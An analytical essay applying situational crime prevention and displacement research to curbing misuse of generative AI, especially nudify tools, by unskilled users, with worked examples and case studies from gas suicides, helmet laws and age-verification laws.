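# Can Friction and Opportunity Reduction Curb Generative AI Misuse by Unsophisticated Actors?

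## Low-skill misuse and the idea of removing opportunities

Some people use generative AI to humiliate, defraud or impersonate others, and much of this misuse takes no technical skill. The Markup (2025) reported that in October 2024 a 13-year-old boy in Wisconsin took a picture of a classmate celebrating her bat mitzvah, made a fake nude from it and shared it on Snapchat. Anyone with a phone can do the same with a nudify tool, which is an app, website or bot that turns an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude or sexual image. According to *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a market survey by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, prices start at about a dollar an image, and most tools give new users a few free images.

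PetaPixel's *Police Report Reveals How Deepfake Nude Photos Took Over a High School* (2024) describes a case at Issaquah High School in Washington State. Students found a nudify app on TikTok and took at least some of the photos they used from Instagram. They posted some of the fakes on Snapchat, sent some by text message and showed some to other students at the lunch table. They targeted around seven students and an adult member of staff, and the app needed only one photo of each person. None of these steps is harder than what teenagers do on their phones every evening. But the operators of TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and the app can each add obstacles to their own service.

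Making realistic deepfakes took some technical skill until recently, as Fortune (2025) noted in its account of a similar case at a Louisiana school. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) examined twenty nudify websites as they stood in August 2024 and found an average price of $0.64. On the forum MrDeepFakes, makers of custom deepfake videos charged $87.50 on average. A video takes more work than a still image, so the two prices are not directly comparable, but the forum's customers also had to know that it existed and deal with a stranger on it. Gibson and colleagues argue that the websites have eliminated the friction that may once have stopped casual curiosity. Friction here means any added step, cost, delay or check between wanting to misuse a tool and succeeding.

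The Wisconsin boy is very probably an unsophisticated actor, meaning a person who can misuse only ready-made tools and could not build, adapt or host one unaided. The term describes skill, regardless of age or malice. It includes an adult fraudster who cannot program, but not a 15-year-old who can retrain an open-weight model (an AI model whose files anyone can download and run outside the developer's control) or the people who operate nudify websites. Unsophisticated actors can produce synthetic intimate images (AI-made sexual images of real people without their consent), scam messages, cloned voices and simple malware that a chatbot writes on request. Ten seconds of audio is enough to clone a voice, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. A 16-year-old in Canada told the reporters he had fed a ten-second voice message from a girl he liked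 into Character.AI, a chatbot service, and made a bot that talks in her voice without her knowledge.

People with little technical skill can still cause serious harm. Scolforo (2026), in *Two private school boys get probation for using AI*, reported that two teenagers in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, made about 350 fake nudes of their classmates. Dozens of victims described the images before the court put the boys on probation.

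### Changing the setting instead of the offender

Criminologists use the term "situational crime prevention" for efforts to stop acts like these by putting obstacles in the way, changing the setting of an offence rather than the people who might commit it. Ronald Clarke gave an early statement of the idea when most of his colleagues thought little of it. *Situational crime prevention* (Clarke, 1980) describes the received view that physical measures such as speed humps merely suppress the impulse to offend, which then comes out on another occasion, perhaps in a more harmful form. On that view, only "social" measures, such as reviving communities and creating jobs, address the underlying causes. Clarke thought this view was biased towards dispositions because it treated crime as something people carry inside them and gave the situation a minor part.

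Three years later he offered a definition, which Evidence-Based Policing's *Refresher* reproduces. The measures target highly specific forms of crime. They manage, design or manipulate the immediate environment, as systematically and permanently as possible, to reduce the opportunities for crime and increase its risks "as perceived by a ...". Perception matters because a measure can work on people who only believe it covers them.

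Part of the reasoning comes from routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published in 1979. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, summarises it as the claim that a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian. A guardian can be a person or a thing such as a lock. If any of the three elements is missing, no crime occurs, however many motivated offenders there are. Nudify tools have changed the supply of suitable targets most. Deepfakes once required hundreds or thousands of photos, so in practice the target had to be a celebrity, but now they require only one. Guardians are also scarce, because when a boy is alone with a phone at night, only the service he is using might be monitoring him.

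By 1997 Clarke had a list of 16 situational techniques. The psychologist Richard Wortley objected that the list dealt only with opportunities, but situations can also create the wish to offend by prompting, pressuring or provoking someone who had no such plan. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, accepted part of the criticism and lengthened the list to 25 techniques in five groups, one of them on provocations. They doubted that provocations matter much in everyday life, where people can usually walk away, and thought them strongest in places like prisons. Pupils cannot easily leave school either, which is some reason to take peer pressure seriously in nudify cases.

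The table lists one technique from each group, the everyday example of it in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, and a generative AI counterpart.

| Group | Technique and everyday example | Generative AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the effort | Control tools: restrict spray paint sales to juveniles | An app store removes nudify apps and blocks searches for them |
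| Raise the risk | Reduce anonymity: taxi driver IDs | An image generator ties every picture to a verified account |
| Reduce the rewards | Deny benefits: graffiti cleaning | A social network takes down a fake nude within 48 hours of a report |
| Reduce provocations | Discourage imitation: censor details of the method | A social network deletes posts that show off a nudify site's results |
| Remove excuses | Alert conscience: "Shoplifting is stealing" | A search engine answers "undress app" with a warning that such images are abuse |

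Some of these measures already exist. The US Take It Down Act has imposed the 48-hour takedown limit since May 2026, and Apple and Google have disabled searches for "nudify" in their app stores.

Operators of nudify sites, meanwhile, do the opposite of what situational prevention recommends. Four of the twenty websites that Gibson and colleagues studied never asked for a login, even from people buying credits, which keeps users' risk low. One boasted of more than 100,000 daily users, implying that use is common. Undress AI, the site that a group of Iowa boys used on about 50 students, gives users free credits for every friend they bring in. A Tech Policy Press summary of a study of 29 undressing apps also describes low prices, encouragement to join a community of users and attempts to shield users from consequences. Operators therefore create much of the opportunity deliberately, and some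 of the measures that situational prevention calls for would undo their sales techniques.

Whether any of this stops people depends on who they are. Cornish and Clarke distinguish the "predatory" offender, who has already decided to offend and weighs only effort, risk and reward, from the "mundane" offender, a generally law-abiding person who occasionally does something wrong that he can excuse to himself. The mundane offender's readiness is provisional, so a reminder or a small obstacle may be enough to stop him. They also describe the beginner in crime, who is unskilled, ambivalent and easily dissuaded. A 13-year-old with a classmate's photo seems to fit that description. But they caution that such people may not be the more serious or persistent offenders, and a planner who forgets this will expect too much. With AI misuse, low skill also doesn't imply low commitment. A man who runs romance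 scams for a living and uses a chatbot to fix his English is technically unsophisticated but predatory in Cornish and Clarke's sense. There is no obvious reason why an appeal to conscience that works on the 13-year-old would work on him.

### Where friction can go

A nudify site looks like one product, but it depends on a string of other companies. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, drew on more than a hundred sources, among them research papers, journalism, lawsuits and statutes, to map the technologies behind AI-made intimate images. They arrive at 11 categories in five roles:

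- **Creation:** training datasets, generative models, and the interfaces (apps, websites, chatbots) through which people use the models.
- **Distribution:** the channels on which images circulate, from social media to dedicated deepfake sites.
- **Proliferation and discovery:** deepfake-making communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores.
- **Infrastructure:** developer platforms that host models and code, and "critical service providers" such as cloud hosting, domain names and sign-in services.
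- **Monetization:** payment processors.

Friction takes a different form at each point. The developer of a closed model, which runs only on the company's own servers, can train it to refuse. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. But unsophisticated actors cannot use an open-weight model until someone else builds an interface for it, so the interface is the more promising place to intervene. Restricting one interface can still leave others open, because a single model can have several. When X limited its Grok chatbot's image replies to paying subscribers in January 2026, free users could still reach the same model through Grok's website and app. Ding and colleagues know of no study that traces which models the nudify apps run on, and the apps' operators do not disclose it, so nobody can say how many of the apps a stricter model developer could disable.

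App stores, search engines and advertising platforms determine whether a beginner finds a tool at all. The Issaquah students came across the app on TikTok. In 2025 the attorneys general of 47 US states and territories wrote to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, complaining that searches such as "undress apps" led straight to the tools with no warning label, and asking the companies to steer users away. Hosting firms can shut a site off completely. Opportunity reduction means removing or restricting the tools, targets or places that make an offence possible, and a shutdown is its plainest form, while friction is its mildest.

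Requiring payment adds a cost, and a card payment leaves a trace that somebody else may notice. 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* describes messages in which a freshman at Radnor High School in Pennsylvania told friends that his parents had taken his phone away over "the app". When asked, he said he had admitted only to the money, not to what the app was. The spending had led his parents to step in before they knew what the app did. But sites can easily weaken this safeguard. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that many display familiar payment logos and then route the transaction through cryptocurrency intermediaries.

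Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes, covering 44 US states, and found that only five explicitly address companies or developers. The rest target individuals who make, solicit or share the images. Minnesota went further in May 2026 with a law that forbids website and app owners from letting users nudify pictures. Threatening individuals with punishment may deter misuse, but it leaves the tools easy to find online.

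The map covers only intimate images and fits other kinds of misuse less well. To draft a fraudulent email, a person needs only a general-purpose assistant that millions of people use for honest letters, not a nudify app, a special host or an affiliate scheme. Obstacles therefore have to go either in that assistant, where they also inconvenience honest users, or at a later stage, at the phone network or the bank.

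### Displacement, diffusion and the total

The old objection to removing opportunities, that an impulse blocked in one place comes out in another, is now called displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists five forms, in which offenders change the time, place, target, method or type of offence. Blocked AI misuse may likewise shift to another tool, site, time, method or target. In 2025 Civitai, a platform for sharing image models, banned models depicting real people. Users then copied more than 5,000 of them to another platform, Hugging Face, according to journalists cited by Ding and colleagues. This is displacement of supply by people with some technical competence, and it does not establish how many beginners followed the models to Hugging Face.

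Displacement is not inevitable. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, point out that under routine activity theory, fewer targets and more guardians should mean less crime. Offenders who choose rationally will switch only if the alternative gives roughly the same benefit without a disproportionate increase in risk or effort. This is a problem for efforts to curb nudify tools, because the alternative is often another website with the same function at the same price.

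Clarke and Weisburd study the reverse effect, diffusion of benefits, in which a measure reduces offending that it did not cover. Their clearest example is a fleet of 80 double-deck buses in the north of England. The operator fitted live cameras to two buses and dummy cameras to three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. Children knew that cameras could identify them but did not know which buses had one. It also helped that the cameras had led to some well-publicised apprehensions of young vandals, and that the operator drove one of the "video buses" round local schools. For AI misuse, diffusion of benefits would be a fall in misuse beyond the tools or places that the measure covered. For example, a pupil who hears that one app reported a boy to the police might stay away from all of them.

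An evaluation has to count both the crime a measure displaces to other areas and any benefits that spread to them. In the Center's worked example, a measure cuts 100 crimes in the target area while 50 more occur in a comparison area, for a net reduction of 50. If crime in the comparison area had fallen by 20 instead, the total reduction would have been 120. Counting only the target area would wrongly give 100 in both cases. Displaced crime is also the hardest part to detect. Clarke and Weisburd quote the criminologist Ken Pease, who argues that if thwarted burglars scatter into robbery, cheque fraud and drug dealing, even total displacement would be lost in the normal variation in crime rates. Users who leave one nudify site can similarly scatter across dozens of others, Telegram bots and general image editors.

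Success therefore has to mean less misuse in total. A company that reports fewer forbidden images on its own service may have made real progress there, but a girl is no better off if her classmate makes the images on the next site in the search results instead.

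## Why small obstacles might stop casual misusers, and why they might not

An obstacle prevents misuse only if it deters someone who would otherwise have gone ahead, and that person does not then do it elsewhere. The usual account of this decision comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. On this account, offenders and other people can want the same things but act differently because they face different costs and benefits.

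Becker wrote the expected value of an offence as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the gain, f the punishment converted into money, p the probability of conviction, and U the satisfaction a person gets from a given amount. The gain includes what Becker called psychic income, so a laugh from friends counts. For someone indifferent to risk, the formula shrinks to Y − p × f, the gain minus the expected punishment. Becker left everything else, such as the person's other options and his willingness to break the law, in one catch-all variable. Clarke's situational techniques also work on effort and guilt, so it helps to take those two out and write the rule like this. A person acts if

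reward > effort + (probability of sanction × severity of sanction) + guilt

In a made-up example, a curious 14-year-old values the fun of faking a classmate's photo at 10 units. Against that, he counts 1 unit for effort, 5 for guilt, and 2 for what he sees as a 1% chance of a punishment as bad as losing 200 units. These add up to 8, so he goes ahead with a margin of 2. A man who wants revenge on a former girlfriend values the same act at 60 and feels only 2 units of guilt, so with the same effort and risk his margin is 55. If the site starts to require a login and a card payment that add 3 units of effort, the boy stops but the man still goes ahead.

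In the model, any small obstacle stops the people with small margins first. The effect in practice depends on how many misusers have small margins, which the model cannot show. In *Identifying "Deterrable" Offenders*, Pogarsky (2002) asked 412 university students to imagine that they had been drinking and had to decide whether to drive home. He classed 62% of them as deterrable. The other 38% seemed unresponsive to the threat of punishment, some because they would not have driven anyway and some because no threat moved them. Students in this last group had driven drunk most often in the past. The students were answering about a hypothetical situation, and about punishment rather than inconvenience. Still, for friction to work, misusers would have to divide in a similar way, into a large group that responds and a smaller, more experienced group that does not.

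The probability in the formula is the person's own estimate. *Criminal Deterrence Research*, a review of the field, reports that, with few exceptions, surveys find less self-reported offending among people who think sanctions are more likely and would harm them more. Part of that link may arise because people who have offended without being punished have learned that the risk is low.

The formula also gives a reason to prefer friction to heavier penalties. If a boy thinks he has one chance in a thousand of getting caught, a punishment as bad as losing 500 weighs half a unit with him. Doubling it adds another half. He pays the cost of an extra step every time, with certainty, before he gets anything. (Becker noted the common view among judges that the probability of punishment deters more than its size; whether that holds for teenagers is a separate question.)

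### Impulse, inconvenience and excuses

The obvious objection is that a boy alone with a phone doesn't weigh gains against risks in this way. Becker thought his approach didn't require him to, since it assumes neither perfect knowledge nor "lightning-fast calculation". Cornish and Clarke accept that real decisions are often abbreviated, especially under strong emotion or the influence of drugs, and treat the model as a way of organising the problem. A more serious weakness is that psychic income can explain any act after the fact, because one can always say that the person enjoyed it enough to do it. The model is therefore useful only when it yields a prediction beforehand.

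Research suggests that minor inconveniences deter people more than their size would imply, even when people have much to gain. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls excessive or unjustified friction, such as needless paperwork, "sludge", and argues in *Sludge Audits* (2020) that it does much more harm than institutions anticipate. The US government imposed 9.78 billion hours of paperwork on Americans in 2015. Sunstein's *Sludge and Ordeals* (2018) argues that such burdens deprive people of life-changing benefits, partly because of inertia and present bias, the habit of weighing today's burdens far above later gains. One of his remedies is automatic enrolment, which makes inertia work in people's favour. An AI company could use inertia against misuse in the same way, for instance with an image editor that refuses photos of real people unless the user finds and changes a setting.

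But the comparison overstates how well friction would work against misuse, for two reasons. Someone blocked by one nudify tool can try another, whereas someone who gives up on a benefit form can't get that benefit elsewhere. Present bias also encourages misuse, because the user gets the picture right away, while a school suspension, if it ever comes, comes weeks later.

Delay may matter more than effort when the urge to misuse a tool is brief. The best-known evidence comes from suicide prevention. Daigle, in *Suicide Prevention Through Means Restriction*, reviewed studies of restrictions on domestic gas, firearms, drugs and bridges, and concluded that the restrictions work. Suicidal crises are often short and many people prefer one particular means, so a person who cannot reach it often does not turn to another. When people do switch, the shift seems to be partial and slow. The urge to fake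 a classmate's picture may also pass quickly. But the analogy is weaker when it comes to substitution, because a boy blocked by one app can try others on the same phone within a minute.

Guilt works differently from the other deterrents. Cornish and Clarke argue that people mostly settle their moral scruples early, while they are becoming ready to offend, and that by the time of the act they are thinking about practical matters. Excuses such as "everybody does it", "it harms nobody" and "she had it coming" help them settle those scruples. People who make synthetic intimate images can also tell themselves that the picture isn't real. A moral reminder at the time of the act can still work on the mundane offender, but Cornish and Clarke warn that it can backfire. A notice declaring that shoplifting is stealing may give someone the idea of shoplifting, and petty or plainly unenforceable rules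 can provoke even law-abiding people.

### A worked example of substitution

In an illustrative case, people make 1,000 attempts a month to create synthetic intimate images, 600 of them on one tool. The tool's operator adds a barrier that blocks 300 of those 600 attempts, but 120 of the blocked attempts (40%) move to another tool. Total misuse falls by 180 attempts, or 18%, although the operator sees a 50% drop in its own logs.

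The general rule is

fall in total misuse = tool's share of misuse × share stopped × (1 − share that moves)

which here is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18. Only the last term changes in the table.

| Blocked attempts that move | Attempts resumed elsewhere | Net fall in attempts | Fall in total misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 300 | 30% |
| 40% | 120 | 180 | 18% |
| 70% | 210 | 90 | 9% |
| 90% | 270 | 30 | 3% |
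| 100% | 300 | 0 | 0% |

If each attempt that moves to another tool remains one attempt, a barrier reduces misuse unless every blocked attempt moves. But one attempt may become several if the new tool is cheaper or makes pictures in batches. Suppose a barrier blocks 300 attempts and 120 of them move. If each of those becomes two and a half attempts, the total is back to 300 and the barrier has achieved nothing, even though 60% of the blocked attempts never resumed. A barrier on a tool that accounts for 5% of all misuse also cannot remove more than 5%, even if it is perfect.

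A barrier can also stop most misusers while stopping only a minority of attempts. Suppose the 600 attempts come from 200 people who try the tool once and 40 who use it ten times a month. A barrier that stops 90% of the one-time users and 10% of the regulars turns away 184 of the 240 people, about three-quarters, but only 220 of the 600 attempts, a little over a third. That is a real gain for the 180 classmates whom the one-time users would have targeted, even if the reduction in the number of images looks modest.

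Age-verification laws for pornography sites are a real example, though they affect adults doing something legal. Since 2023, 25 US states have passed such laws, and Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking visitors from most of those states. In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) followed about 550,000 computers and phones in a commercial browsing panel and compared browsing before and after the blocks with browsing in states that had none. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 sites, about 50 were already on sites that ignored the laws. Another 30 continued on the restricted sites through VPNs, which disguise a visitor's location. Ten moved to the sites that ignored the laws, and ten ended.

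In the formula's terms, the restricted sites had half the market, the barrier stopped 40% of their use, and half of what it stopped moved elsewhere, so total use fell by only 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%, even though the market was large and the block was blunt. Among devices that visited adult sites at all, the lightest third averaged about eight seconds a week, while the heaviest third averaged nearly 37 minutes and accounted for roughly 95% of the time. If use of nudify tools is similarly uneven, which can't be assumed without data, barriers that deter curious users will barely reduce total traffic.

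### Four reasons the gain might vanish

**Users can find free substitutes with a quick search.** In Becker's model, a person compares an offence with his other options, and Becker adds in a footnote that these include other offences with their own risks and penalties. It follows that a barrier never adds more effort than switching would take. If an identity check takes 20 units of effort and finding another site takes 1, a user can avoid the check with 1 unit of effort. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* reports that after the age-verification laws, Google searches for the main site that complied fell by 51% within three months, while searches for a site that did not comply rose by 48.1% and searches for VPN services rose by 23.6%. The percentages have different bases, so the rises do not cancel the fall, but searches clearly shifted toward the non-compliant site and VPNs.

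How readily people switch depends on how alike the options are. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, used the term "choice-structuring properties" for the particular mix of opportunities, costs and benefits that attaches to each kind of crime. Shoplifting and burglary differ on nearly all of these. Two nudify sites hardly differ, which makes this the strongest objection to barriers on a single tool. The reply is to raise the cost of switching itself, at search engines, app stores and advertising platforms. Brown and colleagues offer some support for it. Their data covered more than 200,000 adult sites, yet almost all the time that moved went to the two biggest sites that had ignored the laws, and they saw no meaningful shift to obscure ones. People seem to go to the substitute they have heard of. If so, a few well-known alternatives matter far more than the long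 list behind them. (Outside AI, researchers have measured displacement many times, and it is rarely total.)

**People can keep using a workaround once they learn it.** Between 2015 and 2017 the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave some 900 of about 1,400 Beijing university students free tools to get round Chinese internet censorship. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* summarises the results. Fewer than 5% of the students who received no further encouragement used the tool to read foreign news. Students who also received newsletters and quizzes with small prizes for four months went from spending almost no time on the *New York Times* in Chinese to 5.6 minutes a week, and they went on reading foreign news after the prizes stopped.

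This experiment supports both sides. When interest is weak, people leave even a free workaround unused, so a small obstacle should be enough to stop them. But a little encouragement was enough to create a lasting habit, and schoolboys already get encouragement from friends and advertisements. Friction is therefore most likely to work before the first success, and a barrier will do much less once a year group has shared a working method. Young adults may also learn workarounds faster. In the pornography data, 18- to 24-year-olds cut their use less than 25- to 44-year-olds did, apparently because more of them turned to VPNs. But use fell more on computers in households with children than on those in households without, so the evidence on minors is mixed.

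**Open-weight models cannot be recalled.** *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already retrained thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, the refusals, filters and other controls that developers build in. Open models also trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review that governments commissioned. So open models without safeguards will probably soon be able to do what closed models can do today.

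The common reply is that many users will have neither the ability nor the incentive to strip an open model of its safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes this view and places more concern on highly motivated actors. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that running and retraining the largest open models takes so much expertise that the risk sits mainly with well-resourced groups. That is reassuring about the largest models but much less so about nudify tools, which were already cheap and realistic in 2024 and so cannot need the newest model. The framework also notes that one person can modify a model and put a version without working safeguards into many users' hands. But a beginner still depends on that person's website, bot or app, and friction can be added there. For future models, developers can also filter harmful material out of the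 training data, which some evidence suggests is harder to undo than refusals added afterwards.

**AI assistants now supply the skill that a workaround used to need.** An unsophisticated actor who cannot host a model alone may no longer have to, because an assistant can explain each error message and an agent can carry out the installation. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), a set of interviews with specialists in child safety, scams, harassment, election integrity and violent extremism, found that in most of these fields the speed, volume, sophistication and ease of AI-enabled harm far outpace current protections. The interviewees also saw great potential for defenders in the same technology. These findings are the opinions of people who run the protections, not measurements.

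One reply is that even with an AI assistant's instructions, installing a model takes time, a suitable computer and persistence, and a person who keeps at it for an evening was probably not a casual misuser. The assistant's developer can also train it to refuse, which works when the user states his purpose. It fails when he asks for help installing an ordinary image generator, as honest hobbyists also do, or when he uses one of the uncensored language models that circulate for fraud and hacking. This objection is the hardest of the four to answer, and it will probably become stronger as agents improve. It implies that barriers that depend on the user's ignorance will weaken faster than barriers that depend on his reluctance, such as a payment record his parents can see.

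### What the theory predicts

If the reasoning is right, a barrier should have its largest effect on first-time and curious users. New accounts and first images should fall by more than total images, and the added effort should matter most for people who came through an advertisement or a friend's link without looking for a tool. Committed users should use the tools less for days or weeks, then return through a VPN, a new account or another site.

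Small obstacles should also prevent less misuse when people can easily switch to a similar tool. The same login requirement should achieve less on one of dozens of nudify sites than on a nudify feature in a popular app, whose users never went looking for it. A measure that covers many tools, such as one applied through search engines or payment processors, should work better than an equally strict measure on a single tool.

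If a barrier reduced heavy and casual use in the same proportion, the argument that small obstacles deter casual users more than heavy ones would be wrong. If it worked equally well whether or not a free equivalent was one click away, people would be responding to something other than the added effort, perhaps to the message that somebody disapproves. Testing either point requires data that separate new users from returning ones and follow them to other tools, which visit counts for a single site cannot do.

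## What happened when opportunities were removed outside AI

Criminologists have looked for displacement for decades, mostly in police records of thefts, burglaries and street crime. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational prevention projects and concluded that displacement is the exception rather than the rule. Many evaluators checked for more than one kind of displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* groups these checks by what offenders might have changed.

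| What offenders might change | Checks | Displacement appeared | Diffusion of benefits appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

These percentages are shares of checks, so the 26% means that evaluators saw a change that displacement could explain in about a quarter of the checks, not that a quarter of the prevented crime moved. Only 13 of the studies had the data to compare the size of the displacement with the size of the reduction, and in those the crime that moved to nearby areas was on average smaller than the reduction. Earlier reviews had similar findings. In 1993, John Eck found substantial displacement in three of 33 studies.

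The even balance between displacement and diffusion depends heavily on the first row, though. Without it, displacement appears in 84 of 300 checks (28%) and diffusion in only 52 (17%). The comparison with AI is also weakest for place. Offenders prefer streets they know, so the chance that they move falls with distance, which the Center calls "familiarity decay". A boy can switch from one nudify site to another without having to learn a new neighbourhood.

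The reviews may also miss some displacement. The Center warns that offenders can move to places that supply no data, or to offences that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud. Most evaluators checked only neighbouring areas, often for a short time. Interviews with offenders could show what they missed, but such interviews are rare. When Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright asked burglars in the early 1980s what they did when something prevented a burglary, 43% said they would look for another opportunity. Some took it as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

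### Measuring how much crime moved

In 2003 Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson published the weighted displacement quotient, which compares the crime a measure displaces with the reduction in the treated area. Ratcliffe and Breen used it in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement* to evaluate police patrols in Camden, New Jersey. The evaluator counts crimes in three areas before the measure starts (t0) and while it is in force (t1). A is the treated area, B is the neighboring area where displaced crime would most likely go, and C is a control area that shows the general trend.

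WDQ = (Bt1/Ct1 − Bt0/Ct0) ÷ (At1/Ct1 − At0/Ct0)

Dividing each count by C removes any rise or fall that affects the whole region. The first bracket is positive if crime in B rose relative to the control. The second bracket measures success and is negative if crime in A fell relative to the control.

Suppose crime in the treated area (A) falls from 100 to 60, crime in the neighbouring area (B) rises from 50 to 55, and C stays at 200. The first bracket is 55/200 − 50/200 = 0.025, and the second is 60/200 − 100/200 = −0.2. The quotient is 0.025 ÷ −0.2 = −0.125. Crime fell by 40 in A and rose by 5 in B, so an eighth of the reduction was displaced to B and the net reduction is 35.

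A quotient above 0 points to diffusion of benefits. A quotient between 0 and −1 means that some crime moved, but less than the measure prevented. Below −1, more crime moved than the measure prevented. The scale works only if the second bracket is negative, because a measure that prevented no crime could not have displaced any.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* uses the example of a project to cut crime in rented housing in Lancashire, England. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the treated area and from 178 to 157 in the surrounding area, while they rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. Those counts give a quotient of about +0.26. The Center also estimates that the project prevented about 131 crimes, 104 in the treated area and 27 in the surrounding area, assuming that both would otherwise have followed the control area's trend.

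The quotient has two weaknesses. First, it does not account for chance. In the invented example, the neighbouring area recorded five more crimes, but a count of around 50 can easily vary by about seven from one period to the next by chance. Second, it depends on where the evaluator draws B. Ratcliffe and Breen advise against a uniform ring around the target, because a river or a busy road may mark the edge of the area where offenders feel comfortable. If B is too large, it includes crimes unrelated to the measure.

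Online, B has to be the tools or sites that blocked users would think of next. The browsing data on age-verification laws for pornography came close to covering these. The restricted sites lost 20 of every 100 hours and the sites that ignored the laws gained 10, so if nothing else changed, the quotient is 10 ÷ −20, or −0.5. An AI company that adds a safeguard can measure A from its own logs, but it can't measure B without its competitors' logs.

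### Gas and motorcycle helmets

The best-known case of removing an opportunity concerns suicide, which is also among the hardest tests because the motive is so strong. Gas in British homes used to contain carbon monoxide, which suppliers gradually removed during the 1960s and early 1970s. Domestic gas accounted for 40% of suicides in England and Wales in 1963 and almost none by 1975. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides fell from 5,714 to 3,693 over those years, while they kept rising in most other European countries.

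Gas accounted for about 2,290 suicides in 1963. If those had vanished and nothing else had changed, the total would have fallen by the same number, but it fell by 2,021. Other methods therefore offset roughly 12% of the reduction, a little less than in the invented example. The offset varied by group. Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, in *Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide*, found that deaths from drug overdose partly cancelled the reduction among women and younger men. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, had already noted that suicides by other methods generally rose, markedly in some groups.

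Results abroad were less encouraging. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) collected suicide rates from other places that made their gas less toxic. The table compares the share of suicides by gas before the switch, calculated from those rates, with the change in suicides by all methods. The periods differ by place.

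| Place | Gas's share of suicides before | Change in all suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland | 46% | −10% |
| England and Wales | 43% | −33% |
| Netherlands | 21% | +31% |
| Switzerland | 16% | −18% |
| Australia | 13% | +17% |
| West Germany | 12% | +12% |
| Japan | 8% | +20% |
| Belgium | 4% | +34% |

Gas suicides fell in all eight. But where gas had caused only one suicide in ten or fewer, removing it could not have lowered the total much, and whatever was driving suicide up hid any benefit. Scotland is harder to explain, because gas accounted for a larger share of suicides there than in England and Wales, yet the total barely fell. In *Crime as Opportunity*, Clarke and Mayhew (1989) attributed the weaker results in Scotland and the Netherlands to a coincidental rise in suicide, but they could not rule out displacement. Lim and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of all kinds of poison and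 found no equivalent shift to other methods overall. They thought restrictions were most promising when the poison was both lethal and common.

Motorcycle helmet laws are a case closer to petty misuse. West Germany made helmets compulsory on faster motorcycles in 1976 and on slower ones in 1978, but set no penalty, and motorcycle thefts did not change. In August 1980 police began to fine riders on the spot. Thefts per 1,000 registered motorcycles then fell gradually, and by 1986 they were below 40% of the 1980 level. *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) explains that someone who steals a motorcycle on impulse rarely has a helmet, and a bareheaded rider soon attracts attention. A professional thief brings a helmet. Thefts in London had fallen by 24% in the year after its helmet law, from 5,280 to 3,997. In the Netherlands, the share of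 people in a national survey who had experienced a motorcycle theft fell from 10.0% to 6.4% in a year.

Mayhew and colleagues then checked whether thieves had switched to cars or bicycles, the most likely substitutes for a youth who wants a joyride or a lift home late at night. He is much less likely to mug someone for the taxi fare, which means confronting a victim and risking a heavier sentence. In 1986 West German police recorded about 100,000 fewer motorcycle thefts than in 1980, and only about 6,000 more car thefts. Even if displacement caused that whole increase, which is unlikely because car thefts had been rising at a similar rate before, it would offset only 6% of the fall in motorcycle thefts. Bicycle thefts jumped in 1981 and 1982 but ended the period more than 50,000 below their starting level, although a change in insurance rules and better locks make the bicycle figures harder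 to interpret. Other kinds of theft rose by 21%, so thieves in general had not become less active.

Both cases come from Clarke, who founded the approach and had an incentive to pick examples that worked. But Mayhew and colleagues cite two cases in which crime moved elsewhere. Britain introduced steering-column locks on new cars in 1971, and thieves turned to older cars that had none. Robberies on the New York subway fell after a police campaign, and street robberies rose. The steering locks are the more worrying precedent for AI, because older open-weight models stay in circulation and do not wear out as old cars do.

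### Attacks for hire

Among online cases, the market for denial-of-service attacks most resembles low-skill misuse of AI. These attacks flood a website or game server with traffic to knock it offline. "Booter" services sell them through ordinary-looking websites for a few tens of dollars a month, so customers need no more skill than users of a nudify site. Many customers are young, and a typical grievance is losing a video game.

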